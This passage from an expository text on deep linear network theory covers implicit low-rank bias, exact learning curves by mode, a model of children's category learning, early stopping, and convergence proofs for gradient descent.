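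*The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2026) proves that, without balance, two fully connected networks with the same W and the same D_j generally have different tangent kernels. In the balanced case the kernels agree because an orthogonal change of basis in the hidden layers turns one set of weights into the other. Convolutional layers apply one small filter across the whole input. When that input has two or more dimensions, as images do, the end-to-end filter and the conserved quantities determine the kernel for almost all filters, whether the layers are balanced or not.

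### The eigenvalues of the preconditioner

Let u_r and v_r be the left and right singular vectors of W, with singular values σ_r. The matrices u_r v_{r'}ᵀ are the eigenvectors of P_W, once vectorized. Multiplying u_r v_{r'}ᵀ on the left by a power of WWᵀ only rescales it by a power of σ_r, and multiplying it on the right by a power of WᵀW only rescales it by a power of σ_{r'}. Summing over the layers gives the eigenvalue

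Σ_j σ_r^(2(N−j)/N) σ_{r'}^(2(j−1)/N).

For two layers this is σ_r + σ_{r'}, and for three it is σ_r^(4/3) + (σ_rσ_{r'})^(2/3) + σ_{r'}^(4/3). If W is a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 2 and 0.5, the eigenvalues are:

| Direction | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 1 | 4 | 7.56 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ and u₂v₁ᵀ | 1 | 2.5 | 3.92 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |

When the data matrix X is the identity, these numbers are the rates at which the corresponding parts of the residual shrink at that moment. With one layer, all four parts shrink at the same rate. With two layers, the part along u₁v₁ᵀ shrinks four times as fast as the part along u₂v₂ᵀ, and with three layers it shrinks 6.3 times as fast. For N layers the ratio of these two rates is (σ₁/σ₂)^(2−2/N), which approaches 16 here as N grows.

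Moving W along u₁v₂ᵀ or u₂v₁ᵀ rotates its singular vectors. The eigenvalues for these directions are positive if either singular value is positive, so a rank-one matrix can still turn toward a better direction. But when both singular values are zero, the eigenvalues are zero for every N ≥ 2, and W cannot move along these directions.

### A single output

With one output, W is a row vector w with a single nonzero singular value, its length ‖w‖. Along w, the eigenvalue of P_W is N‖w‖^(2−2/N), and in every perpendicular direction it is ‖w‖^(2−2/N). If g is the one-layer gradient, the end-to-end equation becomes

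dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/N) (g + (N−1) Pr_w g),

where Pr_w g is the part of g that points along w. The factor in front acts as an adaptive step size, which grows as w gets longer. The second term adds extra movement along the direction w already has. For example, if w = (2, 0) and g = (1, 1), one layer moves w at the velocity (−1, −1), two layers at (−4, −2) and three at about (−7.6, −2.5).

Arora, Cohen and Hazan interpret these effects as acceleration. If w starts near zero, its current value is roughly its total movement so far. The step size then grows with the distance travelled, and the extra term favors the direction of past movement, much like momentum, a standard technique that adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Unlike an optimizer with momentum, however, this rule stops moving w as soon as the gradient vanishes. In their regression experiments, the loss curves of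 one layer trained with this rule closely matched those of real two- and three-layer networks.

### Why no regularizer has the same effect

Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved that when there is one output and N is at least three, no regularizer can make a one-layer model reproduce the effect of depth. A regularizer is a term added to the loss, usually to favor some solutions over others. The proof assumes only that the one-layer gradient is continuous near w = 0 and is not zero there.

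Their proof relies on the fact that a gradient field has zero line integral around any closed loop, because the integral equals the change in the underlying function between the start and the end. So they look for a loop on which the integral of the preconditioned gradient is not zero. Let c be the length of g at the origin and e its direction, and choose two small radii r < R. The loop runs straight from −Re to −re, follows a half circle to re, runs straight to Re and returns to −Re along a larger half circle.

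Close to the origin, g is almost constant and equal to ce. On the straight parts, w is parallel to g, so the extra term multiplies the gradient by N. On the arcs, the movement is perpendicular to w, so the extra term contributes nothing. With p = 3 − 2/N, the straight parts contribute 2cN(Rᵖ − rᵖ)/p and the arcs contribute −2c(Rᵖ − rᵖ). The sum is

2c(Rᵖ − rᵖ) (N−1)(N−2)/(3N−2).

This sum is positive for every N > 2, and if the loop is small enough, g varies too little near the origin to cancel it. Hence the preconditioned gradient is not the gradient of any function of w, including any loss plus a regularizer. For N = 2 the sum is zero, and such a function can exist. If the loss is linear, for example, the preconditioned gradient is the gradient of ‖w‖ times the loss.

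Changing how distance is measured does reproduce the effect. Achour, Kohn and Rauhut recount an earlier result that, on the set of matrices of a fixed rank, the balanced flow is steepest descent on the original loss when the inverse of P_W defines the length of a step. Steps along strong singular directions are short under this definition, so the flow moves farther in those directions.

### The speed of each singular value

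Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used the end-to-end equation to find how each singular value of W grows. Write W = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, differentiate with respect to time, and multiply by u_rᵀ on the left and v_r on the right. Since u_r and v_r always have length one, each is perpendicular to its own derivative. Everything except dσ_r/dt drops out, so dσ_r/dt = u_rᵀ(dW/dt)v_r. And since u_r v_rᵀ is an eigenvector of P_W with eigenvalue Nσ_r^(2−2/N),

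dσ_r/dt = −N σ_r^(2−2/N) u_rᵀ G v_r.

The equation holds for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. With two or more layers, a positive singular value cannot reach zero in finite time. The equation has explicit solutions for squared loss on whitened data if the singular vectors start aligned with those of the input-output correlation matrix.

Depth affects the speed only through the factor Nσ_r^(2−2/N). For a singular value of 0.01, the factor is 1 with one layer, 0.02 with two and about 0.0065 with three. For a singular value of 1, it equals the number of layers. Small singular values therefore grow slowly at first and then speed up, and the change is sharper in deeper networks.

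This favors low-rank solutions, because a singular value that starts slightly larger, or has a slightly larger gradient, can grow much larger than the others. Suppose the training data consist of a single measurement, a weighted sum of the entries of W, and the singular vectors have stopped turning. The gradient along each mode is then the same residual times a constant for that mode. Suppose also that two singular values both start at 0.01, and the first has twice the gradient of the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.505 with one layer, 0.1 with two and 0.045 with three. With three layers, the second can never exceed 0.08, however large the first becomes.

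Arora, Hu and colleagues proved that the singular vectors can stop rotating only when they align with those of G. In the runs they plotted, the two sets were largely aligned while the singular values were changing.

### Completing a matrix from a few entries

The bias affects the final answer only if several matrices fit the data equally well. The standard example is matrix completion, where the task is to recover a whole matrix from some of its entries, such as predicting how users would rate films they have not rated from the ratings they have given. Each known entry is a training example, and the unknown ones test how well the network generalizes.

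With one layer, the gradient with respect to the unknown entries is zero, so gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. With more layers, P_W is not diagonal in general, so an error in a known entry also changes the unknown ones. K is the block of P_W whose rows and columns correspond to the known entries.

Arora, Hu and colleagues made random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and trained linear networks of depth two, three and four on randomly chosen entries. All hidden layers had width 100, so the networks could represent matrices of any rank. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001, and the loss had no regularizer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) gives the number of degrees of freedom of a d × d matrix of rank r as r(2d − r), which is 975 for a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. In principle, then, a fraction of the matrix's 10,000 entries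 can be enough to recover it.

All three depths recovered the matrix almost perfectly when many entries were known, but when few were known, the networks with three and four layers had much smaller errors than the one with two. Results varied little across three random starts, and a similar experiment with random weighted sums of entries instead of single entries showed the same pattern.

They also trained on 10,000 film ratings from the 943 × 1,682 MovieLens matrix. As depth rose from one to three, the learned matrix had a few larger singular values and many smaller ones. They plotted the singular values and vectors for this data set but not the error on unseen ratings. The evidence that low rank improves prediction therefore comes from synthetic matrices built to have low rank.

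### Whether a norm explains the bias

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Minimizing it subject to the known entries is a convex problem, and with enough entries the solution is usually the original low-rank matrix. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer network automatically converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit, provided the steps are small enough and the initial weights are close enough to zero. They proved this for the case where the measurement matrices commute.

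Arora, Hu and colleagues gave reasons to doubt the conjecture. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, so the theory behind the conjecture predicts the same solution for two layers as for four, but their own experiments had found that depth matters. Replacing the nuclear norm with a norm-like quantity closer to rank, such as the sum of σᵖ over the singular values σ with p below 1, would not explain the commuting case. In one of their examples, gradient flow converges to diag(1, 1, 0). Changing the (1,2) and (2,1) entries from 0 to 0.5 still fits the data and leaves the nuclear norm at 2, but the nonzero singular values become 1.5 and 0.5, and the sum of their square roots falls from 2 to 1.93.

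They also compared the trained networks with the solution of smallest nuclear norm. When many entries were known, both matched the true matrix, so those experiments cannot distinguish the conjecture from a bias toward low rank. When few were known, the networks had a higher nuclear norm than that solution and a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. Both differences were larger at depth three than at depth two. Halving the initial weights twice moved the two-layer networks toward lower rank but did not affect the deeper ones. The researchers suspected that no single norm describes the bias.

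Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2 × 2 matrix to prove that balanced gradient flow can fit the known entries without minimizing a norm. The off-diagonal entries are both 1, the lower right entry is 0, and the upper left entry x is unknown. The nuclear norm is smallest, at 2, when x = 0. Every matrix that fits the known entries has determinant −1. Singular values cannot reach zero under balanced gradient flow, so the determinant of W cannot change sign. If it starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1 as the network fits the data. The lower right entry approaches 0, so the magnitude of x must grow without bound.

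Every norm of W then goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero, while W gets closer to having rank one. At x = 10, for example, its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. A random start gives a positive determinant with probability one half, at any depth of two or more and however small the weights. The theorem assumes the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for two layers that start from a multiple of the identity and observed it in experiments otherwise. If the known entry 0 is replaced by a small number ε, x no longer diverges, but the guaranteed lower bound on its size is still of order 1/ε.

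Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave a counterexample in which every solution stays finite, in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They chose six known entries of a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, all equal to 1 or 100. One matrix that fits these entries has rank two and nuclear norm 400, and another has rank one and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights converges to the rank-one matrix. Zhao therefore treats the general conjecture as false, but notes that low-rank recovery holds when the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, which means they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

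Li and colleagues also proposed replacing the norm with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning. When a two-layer network's weights are near zero, they grow almost exponentially, and the fastest-growing direction soon becomes much larger than the rest, so W is nearly of rank one. W then approaches the best fit it can reach with that rank. If this does not fit the data, W stays nearby for a while, adds a second direction and approaches a solution of rank two, and so on until it fits the data. They proved that gradient flow follows the algorithm through the first phase, and through later phases under further technical assumptions. In experiments on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three with 30 percent of its entries known, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the initial weights were smaller.

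A greedy search may not find the lowest possible rank. Razin and Cohen point out that minimizing rank is computationally hard in the worst case and suggest that gradient descent searches for low rank only locally.

For deeper networks, Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the early part of training, starting from a small multiple of the identity. They found that with three or more layers, the initial weights don't have to be nearly as small for the greedy behavior to appear. In the example with two competing singular values, suppose both start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01. By the time the faster one reaches 1, the slower one has reached 0.01 with two layers but only about 0.0007 with three. With two layers, both would have to start at about 0.0000005 to produce the same gap.

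## Exact learning curves, one mode at a time

The speed at which a singular value of W changes depends on the singular vectors of W, which usually turn during training. They stay fixed if the inputs are whitened, so that XXᵀ = I, and the initial weights line up with the singular vectors of the task. Under these two assumptions, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives an exact formula for the whole course of training.

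### From matrices to single numbers

On whitened data, the gradient with respect to W is G = W − Φ, where the target matrix Φ = YXᵀ is the linear map that best fits the data. Its singular value decomposition Φ = USVᵀ splits the task into modes. Each mode pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two covary in the data.

In an aligned start, the layers have the form

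W_1 = Q_1A_1Vᵀ, W_j = Q_jA_jQ_{j−1}ᵀ, W_N = UA_NQ_{N−1}ᵀ,

where every A_j is diagonal and the Q_j are any orthogonal matrices. In the product, each Q_j meets its own transpose and cancels, which leaves W = U(A_N ··· A_1)Vᵀ. The gradient G then has the same singular vectors as Φ. When G goes into the formula for a layer's gradient, the same cancellation leaves a diagonal matrix between Q_j and Q_{j−1}ᵀ. A step of training therefore changes A_j but not the directions, and the network stays aligned. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) gives a short proof of this for two layers. The hidden layers can have different widths.

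Each mode now consists of N numbers a_1 to a_N, one from each layer, which have no effect on the other modes. They follow gradient flow on ½(s − a_1 ··· a_N)², the loss of a network with one number per layer, so a large aligned network trains like a collection of these tiny ones. If the N numbers start out equal, they stay equal. Their product σ, the learned strength of the mode, obeys

dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N)(s − σ).

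(Saxe and colleagues count layers of neurons instead of weight matrices, so the depth in their formulas is N + 1.)

### Why training stalls and then speeds up

When the layers are balanced and the data is whitened, the factor Nσ^(2−2/N) is an eigenvalue of K. Its eigenvector is vec(uvᵀX), the pattern of outputs that the mode produces on the training data, and the residual along that pattern is σ − s. The mode equation is therefore one component of d vec(R)/dt = −K vec(R).

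During aligned training, the eigenvectors of K stay fixed and only its eigenvalues change, so its values at different times commute. This makes the simple exponential solution exact, although it fails for a general changing K. In each mode, the remaining error s − σ equals its initial value times exp(−∫Nσ^(2−2/N) dt).

The loss plateaus while that eigenvalue is tiny. The plateau ends once σ has grown, because the eigenvalue grows with σ. With one layer, the eigenvalue is 1 throughout training, so there is no plateau.

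### The S-shaped curve of a two-layer network

With two layers, the mode equation is dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ). Dividing by σ(s − σ) shows that the logarithm of σ/(s − σ), the ratio of what the network has learned to what remains, grows at the constant rate 2s. Solving for σ gives

σ(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ₀),

where σ₀ is the initial strength. The curve is S-shaped. It starts almost flat, grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and levels off at s. The mode reaches half its target at t = ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s). For the time to go from a small ε to within ε of the target, Saxe and colleagues obtain about (1/s) ln(s/ε). Apart from the logarithm, the learning time is proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

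Suppose a task has two modes, with s = 3 and s = 1, and both start at 0.001. They reach half strength at t = 1.33 and t = 3.45.

| Time | Strong mode, σ | Its eigenvalue of K | Weak mode, σ | Its eigenvalue of K | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.71 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 3.99 |
| 2 | 2.946 | 5.89 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3.000 | 6.00 | 0.288 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
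| 5 | 3.000 | 6.00 | 0.957 | 1.91 | 0.001 |

At t = 2 the network has almost finished learning the strong mode and has barely begun learning the weak one. A single layer would bring both modes to half strength at t = 0.69, because its eigenvalues are both 1. Depth delays both modes here, but the weak one more.

A mode's starting strength affects when it rises but not how long the rise takes. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the target takes ln(81)/(2s), which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one. Reducing σ₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 delays the half-learning times to 2.49 and 6.91. As the initial weights shrink, the rise becomes arbitrarily short relative to the delay before it, so learning looks like a series of sudden jumps.

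The two layers may also hold the mode with unequal strengths a_1 and a_2. The eigenvalue of K is then a_1² + a_2² = √(δ² + 4σ²), where δ = a_2² − a_1² is conserved, so the eigenvalue is always at least |δ|. With s = 1, a mode that starts with strengths 0.1 and 0.1 reaches half its target at t = 2.30, while one that starts with 0.01 and 1, which have the same product, reaches it at t = 0.59. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) proved that as |δ| grows, the S-shaped curve turns into the exponential s(1 − e^(−|δ|t)), and all modes rise together at the rate |δ|. The order in which a two-layer network learns its modes therefore depends on the balance between the layers as well as on the data.

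### Three layers and more

At σ = 0.001, the eigenvalue is 0.002 with two layers and 3 × 0.001^(4/3) = 0.0003 with three, so the three-layer network takes longer to learn. In the example, adding the third layer raises the half-learning time from 1.33 to 3.14 for s = 3 and from 3.45 to 9.14 for s = 1.

Depth also changes how the waiting time depends on the initial strength σ₀. Integrating the mode equation for small σ and N ≥ 3 gives a waiting time of about σ₀^(−(1−2/N))/((N−2)s), whereas with two layers it grows only logarithmically as σ₀ shrinks. For s = 1, reducing σ₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the half-learning time with two layers but raises it from 9 to 99 with three.

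Once σ is no longer small, deeper networks catch up quickly. The eigenvalue at the end of training is Ns^(2−2/N). For s = 3, this is 6 with two layers and about 13 with three.

### Infinitely many layers

For very large N, with σ₀ held fixed, the mode equation becomes dσ/dt = Nσ²(s − σ). The time it takes to go from σ₀ to σ is

t = (1/N) [(1/s²) ln(σ(s − σ₀)/(σ₀(s − σ))) + 1/(sσ₀) − 1/(sσ)],

which goes to zero as N grows. This looks as if infinite depth made learning instantaneous, but gradient descent takes finite steps and becomes unstable if they are too large. The curvature of the loss along a mode is greatest at the solution, where it equals the final eigenvalue of K, Ns^(2−2/N). The learning rate therefore has to fall roughly as 1/(Ns²).

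Set η = c/(Ns^(2−2/N)) for some small constant c. Dividing the training time by η gives the approximate number of steps:

- with two layers, (1/c) ln(σ(s − σ₀)/(σ₀(s − σ)));
- with infinitely many, the same number plus (1/c)(s/σ₀ − s/σ).

Depth therefore delays learning by at most s/(cσ₀) steps, a bound that grows as the initial strength σ₀ shrinks. With s = 1 and c = 0.1, a mode that starts at 0.1 needs about 22 steps to reach half its target with two layers and about 102 with infinitely many. A mode that starts at 0.001 needs about 69 steps with two layers and about 10,000 with infinitely many. Saxe and colleagues compare numbers of steps, but each step takes more computation in a deeper network.

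The result holds only if σ₀ stays fixed as layers are added, so the strength in each layer, σ₀^(1/N), has to approach 1. For σ₀ = 0.001 and 100 layers, it is 0.93. If each layer instead has strength 0.5, σ₀ falls from about 0.001 with ten layers to about 10⁻³⁰ with a hundred, and the delay grows exponentially with depth.

Common random initializations have a similar problem. Suitably scaled Gaussian weights keep outputs about as large as inputs, but as depth grows, most singular values of the product of the weight matrices become vanishingly small and a few become very large, so most modes begin on a long plateau. If each layer is a random orthogonal matrix, every singular value of the product is 1. With square layers and whitened inputs, every nonzero eigenvalue of K then starts at N, so no direction begins on a plateau. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, training time grew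 with depth under Gaussian initialization but not under orthogonal initialization.

### Correlated inputs

Without whitening, the gradient is G = WXXᵀ − YXᵀ, and the input correlations XXᵀ can mix the modes. The modes still evolve independently if the right singular vectors of YXᵀ are also eigenvectors of XXᵀ. With two layers, a mode whose input direction has eigenvalue d then obeys dσ/dt = 2σ(s − dσ). It initially grows at the rate 2s and ends at s/d. For example, modes with s = d = 3 and s = d = 1 both end at strength 1, but the first reaches it three times as fast. With one layer, the speed depends on d instead of s.

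Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that this case holds whenever XᵀX and YᵀY commute. XᵀX measures the similarity between each pair of inputs, and YᵀY measures the similarity between each pair of targets, so the condition roughly requires inputs and targets to have compatible patterns of similarity.

Ordinary data need not satisfy this condition. Let XXᵀ have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and let the best-fitting map be diag(3, 1). The eigenvectors of XXᵀ point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the stronger right singular vector of YXᵀ points along (0.87, 0.49). The modes then interact, so the scalar equations no longer hold. Advani and Saxe (2017) point out in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* that even if the condition holds with unlimited data, it typically fails on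 a finite sample.

### Starts that are not aligned

Alignment is a condition on the weights and the data together, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that standard ways of choosing initial weights do not satisfy it automatically. What happens without it is easiest to see with two layers. Let p_r = W_1v_r be the hidden activity that input direction r produces, and let q_r = W_2ᵀu_r be the hidden activity that drives output direction r. Apart from a constant, the loss is

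½ Σ_r (s_r − p_r·q_r)² + ½ Σ_{r≠k} (p_r·q_k)².

The first sum pulls p_r and q_r toward each other and makes them grow. The second pushes the vectors of different modes apart. If the weights start aligned, the second sum stays zero. Otherwise, modes compete for the same hidden units, which slows learning. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation for small random initial weights.

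Some unaligned initializations also have exact solutions. In 1998 Kenji Fukumizu solved two-layer networks with whitened inputs and balanced weights. Dominé and colleagues extended the solution to weights with W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ = δI, provided the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. The method stacks W_1ᵀ on top of W_2 and tracks the product of this tall matrix with its transpose. The blocks of that product are W_1ᵀW_1, W_2W_2ᵀ, W and Wᵀ, which are enough to compute K and the residual. The product obeys a matrix Riccati equation, a quadratic differential equation with a known solution, so K(t) has an explicit formula even though its eigenvectors rotate during training.

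The strengths can also start with the wrong sign. Suppose a balanced two-layer network has learned a mode at strength s, and the targets then switch to −s, a setting Dominé and colleagues call reversal learning. The strength falls toward zero but, like any singular value under balanced gradient flow, never reaches it. In simulations, rounding errors did push balanced networks past the saddle at zero, but very slowly. When δ is not zero, the eigenvalue never falls below |δ|, and the network relearns the task.

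### How categories differentiate in childhood

Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, and their development can change abruptly after long stable periods. The mode equation suggests an explanation, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) developed in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their two-layer network takes an item, such as a canary, as input and learns to output the item's properties.

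Here is a slightly enlarged version of one of their examples. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Each item has its own input unit, so the inputs are whitened. The task has four modes:

| Mode | Target strength s | Half-learning time from σ₀ = 0.001 |
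|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45 |

The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data. Saxe and colleagues showed that this also holds for larger data sets in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change along the way. Splits near the root have larger singular values than those near the leaves.

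The theory also accounts for false beliefs that children could not have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones. In the example, the network's answer to whether a salmon can fly is the sum of the modes' contributions. Once learned, the first two modes contribute +¼ each and the canary-versus-salmon mode contributes −½, so the final answer is correctly zero. But the network learns the negative mode last, so its answer rises to about 0.38 at t = 2.6 before falling back. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, the contributions grow in proportion to one another, so the answer stays at zero.

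A similar calculation describes how the network extends a new fact to other items. Suppose it learns that a canary has a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property change. The network then predicts the property for other items in proportion to how similar their hidden representations are to the canary's. If it has learned only the first mode, it predicts the property equally for all four items. When it has learned every mode, its prediction is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak, compared with 1 for the canary. Children's generalizations also tend to narrow with age.

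The agreement with child development is qualitative. The order of learning depends on the structure of the data, and Saxe and colleagues constructed hierarchies in which mid-level categories, such as birds, have the largest singular values, so the network learns them first. They note that a linear network cannot capture abilities such as context-dependent reasoning or working out causes.

Rubruck and colleagues compared networks and people on the same kind of hierarchical task. Over three days, people learned which plants went with which planets. Early on, they became worse at rejecting wrong answers at the top level of the hierarchy, as if they were giving the average answer regardless of the question. Convolutional networks and linear networks with a bias term (a constant added to each hidden unit) made the same mistake, but linear networks without one did not.

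A bias term acts as an extra input that always equals 1, which strengthens whatever the examples have in common. In the four-item example, it raises the shared mode's s from 2.65 to 5.92 and cuts its half-learning time from 1.49 to 0.60. Correlated inputs can have the same effect, and the experiment could not determine which mechanism operates in people. One-layer networks also showed the early bias, but it faded sooner than in two-layer networks. In this respect, one-layer networks seemed closer to the human learners, which weakens the case that depth explains this part of human learning.

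### Generalization and early stopping

A network can reduce its training error by fitting noise, which raises its error on new examples. Advani and Saxe call this overtraining. They first analysed it in a one-layer network, where K is constant and the theory doesn't require alignment. A "teacher" network with random weights labels n random inputs, with noise added to the labels, and a "student" network trains on these examples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise.

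Take a direction in which the inputs have eigenvalue λ, scale the teacher's weights to have variance 1, and start the student at zero. The student's expected squared error in this direction is

e^(−2λt) + (1 − e^(−λt))²/(λ·SNR).

The first term falls as the student learns the teacher's rule, while the second rises as the student fits the noise. Their sum is smallest at t = ln(λ·SNR + 1)/λ, so the best stopping time grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only logarithmically.

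With SNR = 5 and λ = 1, the best time to stop is 1.79, when the error is 0.17, and training forever leaves an error of 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the best time to stop is 4.05, when the error is 0.67, but training forever raises it to 2, twice the error of an untrained student. Directions with small eigenvalues are the slowest to learn and the most vulnerable to noise, so stopping early keeps most of the noise out.

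No single stopping time is best for every direction, but in an example with SNR = 5, stopping at the best overall time gave an error within 3 percent of that of optimally tuned L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. No method can do better than optimally tuned L2 regularization when the noise and the teacher's weights are Gaussian.

The amount of data matters because it determines the eigenvalues. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. When both are large, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². The lower limit is 0.09 at α = ½ and 0.17 at α = 2. It falls to zero at α = 1, where some eigenvalues are arbitrarily small and overtraining is worst. With fewer examples than dimensions, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero. The student's weights never move in those directions, so training cannot remove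 the error that large initial weights cause there.

For deep networks, Advani and Saxe could not use the 2013 solution, because the inputs and targets in a finite noisy sample do not share singular vectors. They found a different exact reduction for networks with a single output. It assumes that every layer after the first starts with rank one, and it allows correlated inputs. Depth affects all directions through one shared factor, which is small when the weights are small and so produces a plateau at the start. Otherwise each direction behaves much as it does in a one-layer network, and directions with small eigenvalues are still learned last. They therefore expect early stopping to work about as well in deep linear networks as in shallow ones.

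The reduction also shows a tradeoff in choosing the initial weights. Small weights start the network near a saddle, which slows learning, while large ones can persist in directions without data and raise the error on new examples. The argument does not extend easily to several outputs, where deep networks can learn in stages and shallow ones cannot. For that case, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, mention the hypothesis that learning strong modes first may help a network generalize by separating signal from noise.

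## Proofs that gradient descent converges

In this section, K acts only on error that some linear map could remove. Gradient flow converges exponentially if the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above a positive constant. Because of the saddles, no such bound holds for all starting weights, so each convergence proof chooses a set of starting weights and shows that training from them stays away from the saddles. With finite steps, the proof also needs an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, because that eigenvalue limits the learning rate.

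Most of the proofs guarantee linear convergence. Each step multiplies the excess loss by at most a fixed factor below one, so each further digit of accuracy takes at most a fixed number of steps.

### Starting near the target

When the layers are balanced and the data are whitened, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least σ_min(W)^(2−2/N), where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of the end-to-end matrix. A positive lower bound on σ_min(W) is then enough to prove convergence. In their convergence analysis, Arora and colleagues derive this bound from the size of the initial loss.

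They say that W has a deficiency margin c > 0 with respect to the target matrix Φ if

‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c.

The closest rank-deficient matrix to Φ lies at distance σ_min(Φ), so the condition puts W closer to Φ than any rank-deficient matrix. Moving a matrix by some distance lowers its smallest singular value by at most that distance. Therefore, if a matrix is at least as close to Φ as W is, all its singular values are at least c.

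With exact balance and gradient flow, the proof is short. On whitened data the loss is L = ½‖W − Φ‖², apart from a constant, so the gradient G = W − Φ satisfies ‖G‖² = 2L. The end-to-end equation then gives

dL/dt = −vec(G)ᵀ P_W vec(G) ≤ −2σ_min(W)^(2−2/N) L.

The loss never rises, so W never gets farther from Φ than it was at the start, and σ_min(W) stays at or above c. Therefore L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2c^(2−2/N) t). For example, if Φ = diag(3, 1) and a two-layer network starts at W = diag(2.5, 0.7), the initial distance between W and Φ is 0.58 and the margin c is 0.42. The loss then at least halves every 0.83 units of time.

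The full theorem allows finite steps and approximate balance. It requires ‖W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ‖ ≤ δ for every pair of adjacent layers, with

δ = c² / (256 N³ ‖Φ‖^(2−2/N)) and η ≤ c^(4−2/N) / (6144 N³ ‖Φ‖^(6−4/N)).

Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε within log(L(0)/ε) / (η c^(2−2/N)) steps. The proof is by induction. If the loss has fallen at every step so far, the imbalance stays below 2δ and every layer's largest singular value stays at or below (4‖Φ‖)^(1/N). These two bounds imply that the loss falls again at the next step.

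The theorem's constants are very pessimistic. With three layers, ‖Φ‖ = 1 and c = ½, it allows a learning rate of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ and guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the loss after about 29 million steps. Arora and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a real regression task, and it needed a few hundred steps when they chose the scale of the initial weights well.

The margin condition also rules out many ordinary initializations. If Φ has two or more singular values, the zero matrix is farther from Φ than the nearest rank-deficient matrix is. In the example, W = 0 is at distance 3.16 from Φ, but the theorem requires a distance below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover networks that start near zero and learn their modes one at a time. With a single output, Φ is a row vector and σ_min(Φ) is its length, so an initialization meets the condition if it is closer to Φ than the zero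 vector is. About half of very small random vectors do.

For that case, Arora and colleagues prove convergence with any fixed probability below one half when the input dimension is large enough. They draw W at random and split it evenly among the N layers, giving each layer the Nth root of W's singular values. Very small initial weights make the guaranteed rate slow, because the margin c can't be much larger than the length of the starting vector. When each layer is drawn independently, as is usual, they bound the probability of approximate balance and the probability of a positive margin separately, but leave open how often both hold at once.

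### Dropping either assumption

If either condition is dropped, some networks fail to train. Imbalance can make K too large. Take two scalar weights with target 1, w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.005. Their product is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5, but K is about 10,000. With η = 0.01, the residual goes from −0.5 to 49.5 in one step and to about −4,900 in the next. A smaller learning rate would work for this start but fail for a more unbalanced one. Arora and colleagues prove that, for networks of even depth with square layers, no learning rate works for all starts that have a positive margin.

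Gradient flow doesn't have this problem. For two layers, *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) proves that a positive margin is enough for exponential convergence, however unbalanced the layers are. So, at least for two layers, the balance condition in the theorem of Arora and colleagues comes from taking finite steps.

Without the margin, K can go to zero. Suppose two scalar weights both start at 1 and the target is −1. The layers are balanced, and the weights get the same gradient at every step, so they stay equal. Their product is then a square, which can't be negative, so the loss never falls below ½ at any learning rate. With small steps, both weights shrink toward zero, and so does K = 2w², where w is their shared value.

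### Starting from the identity

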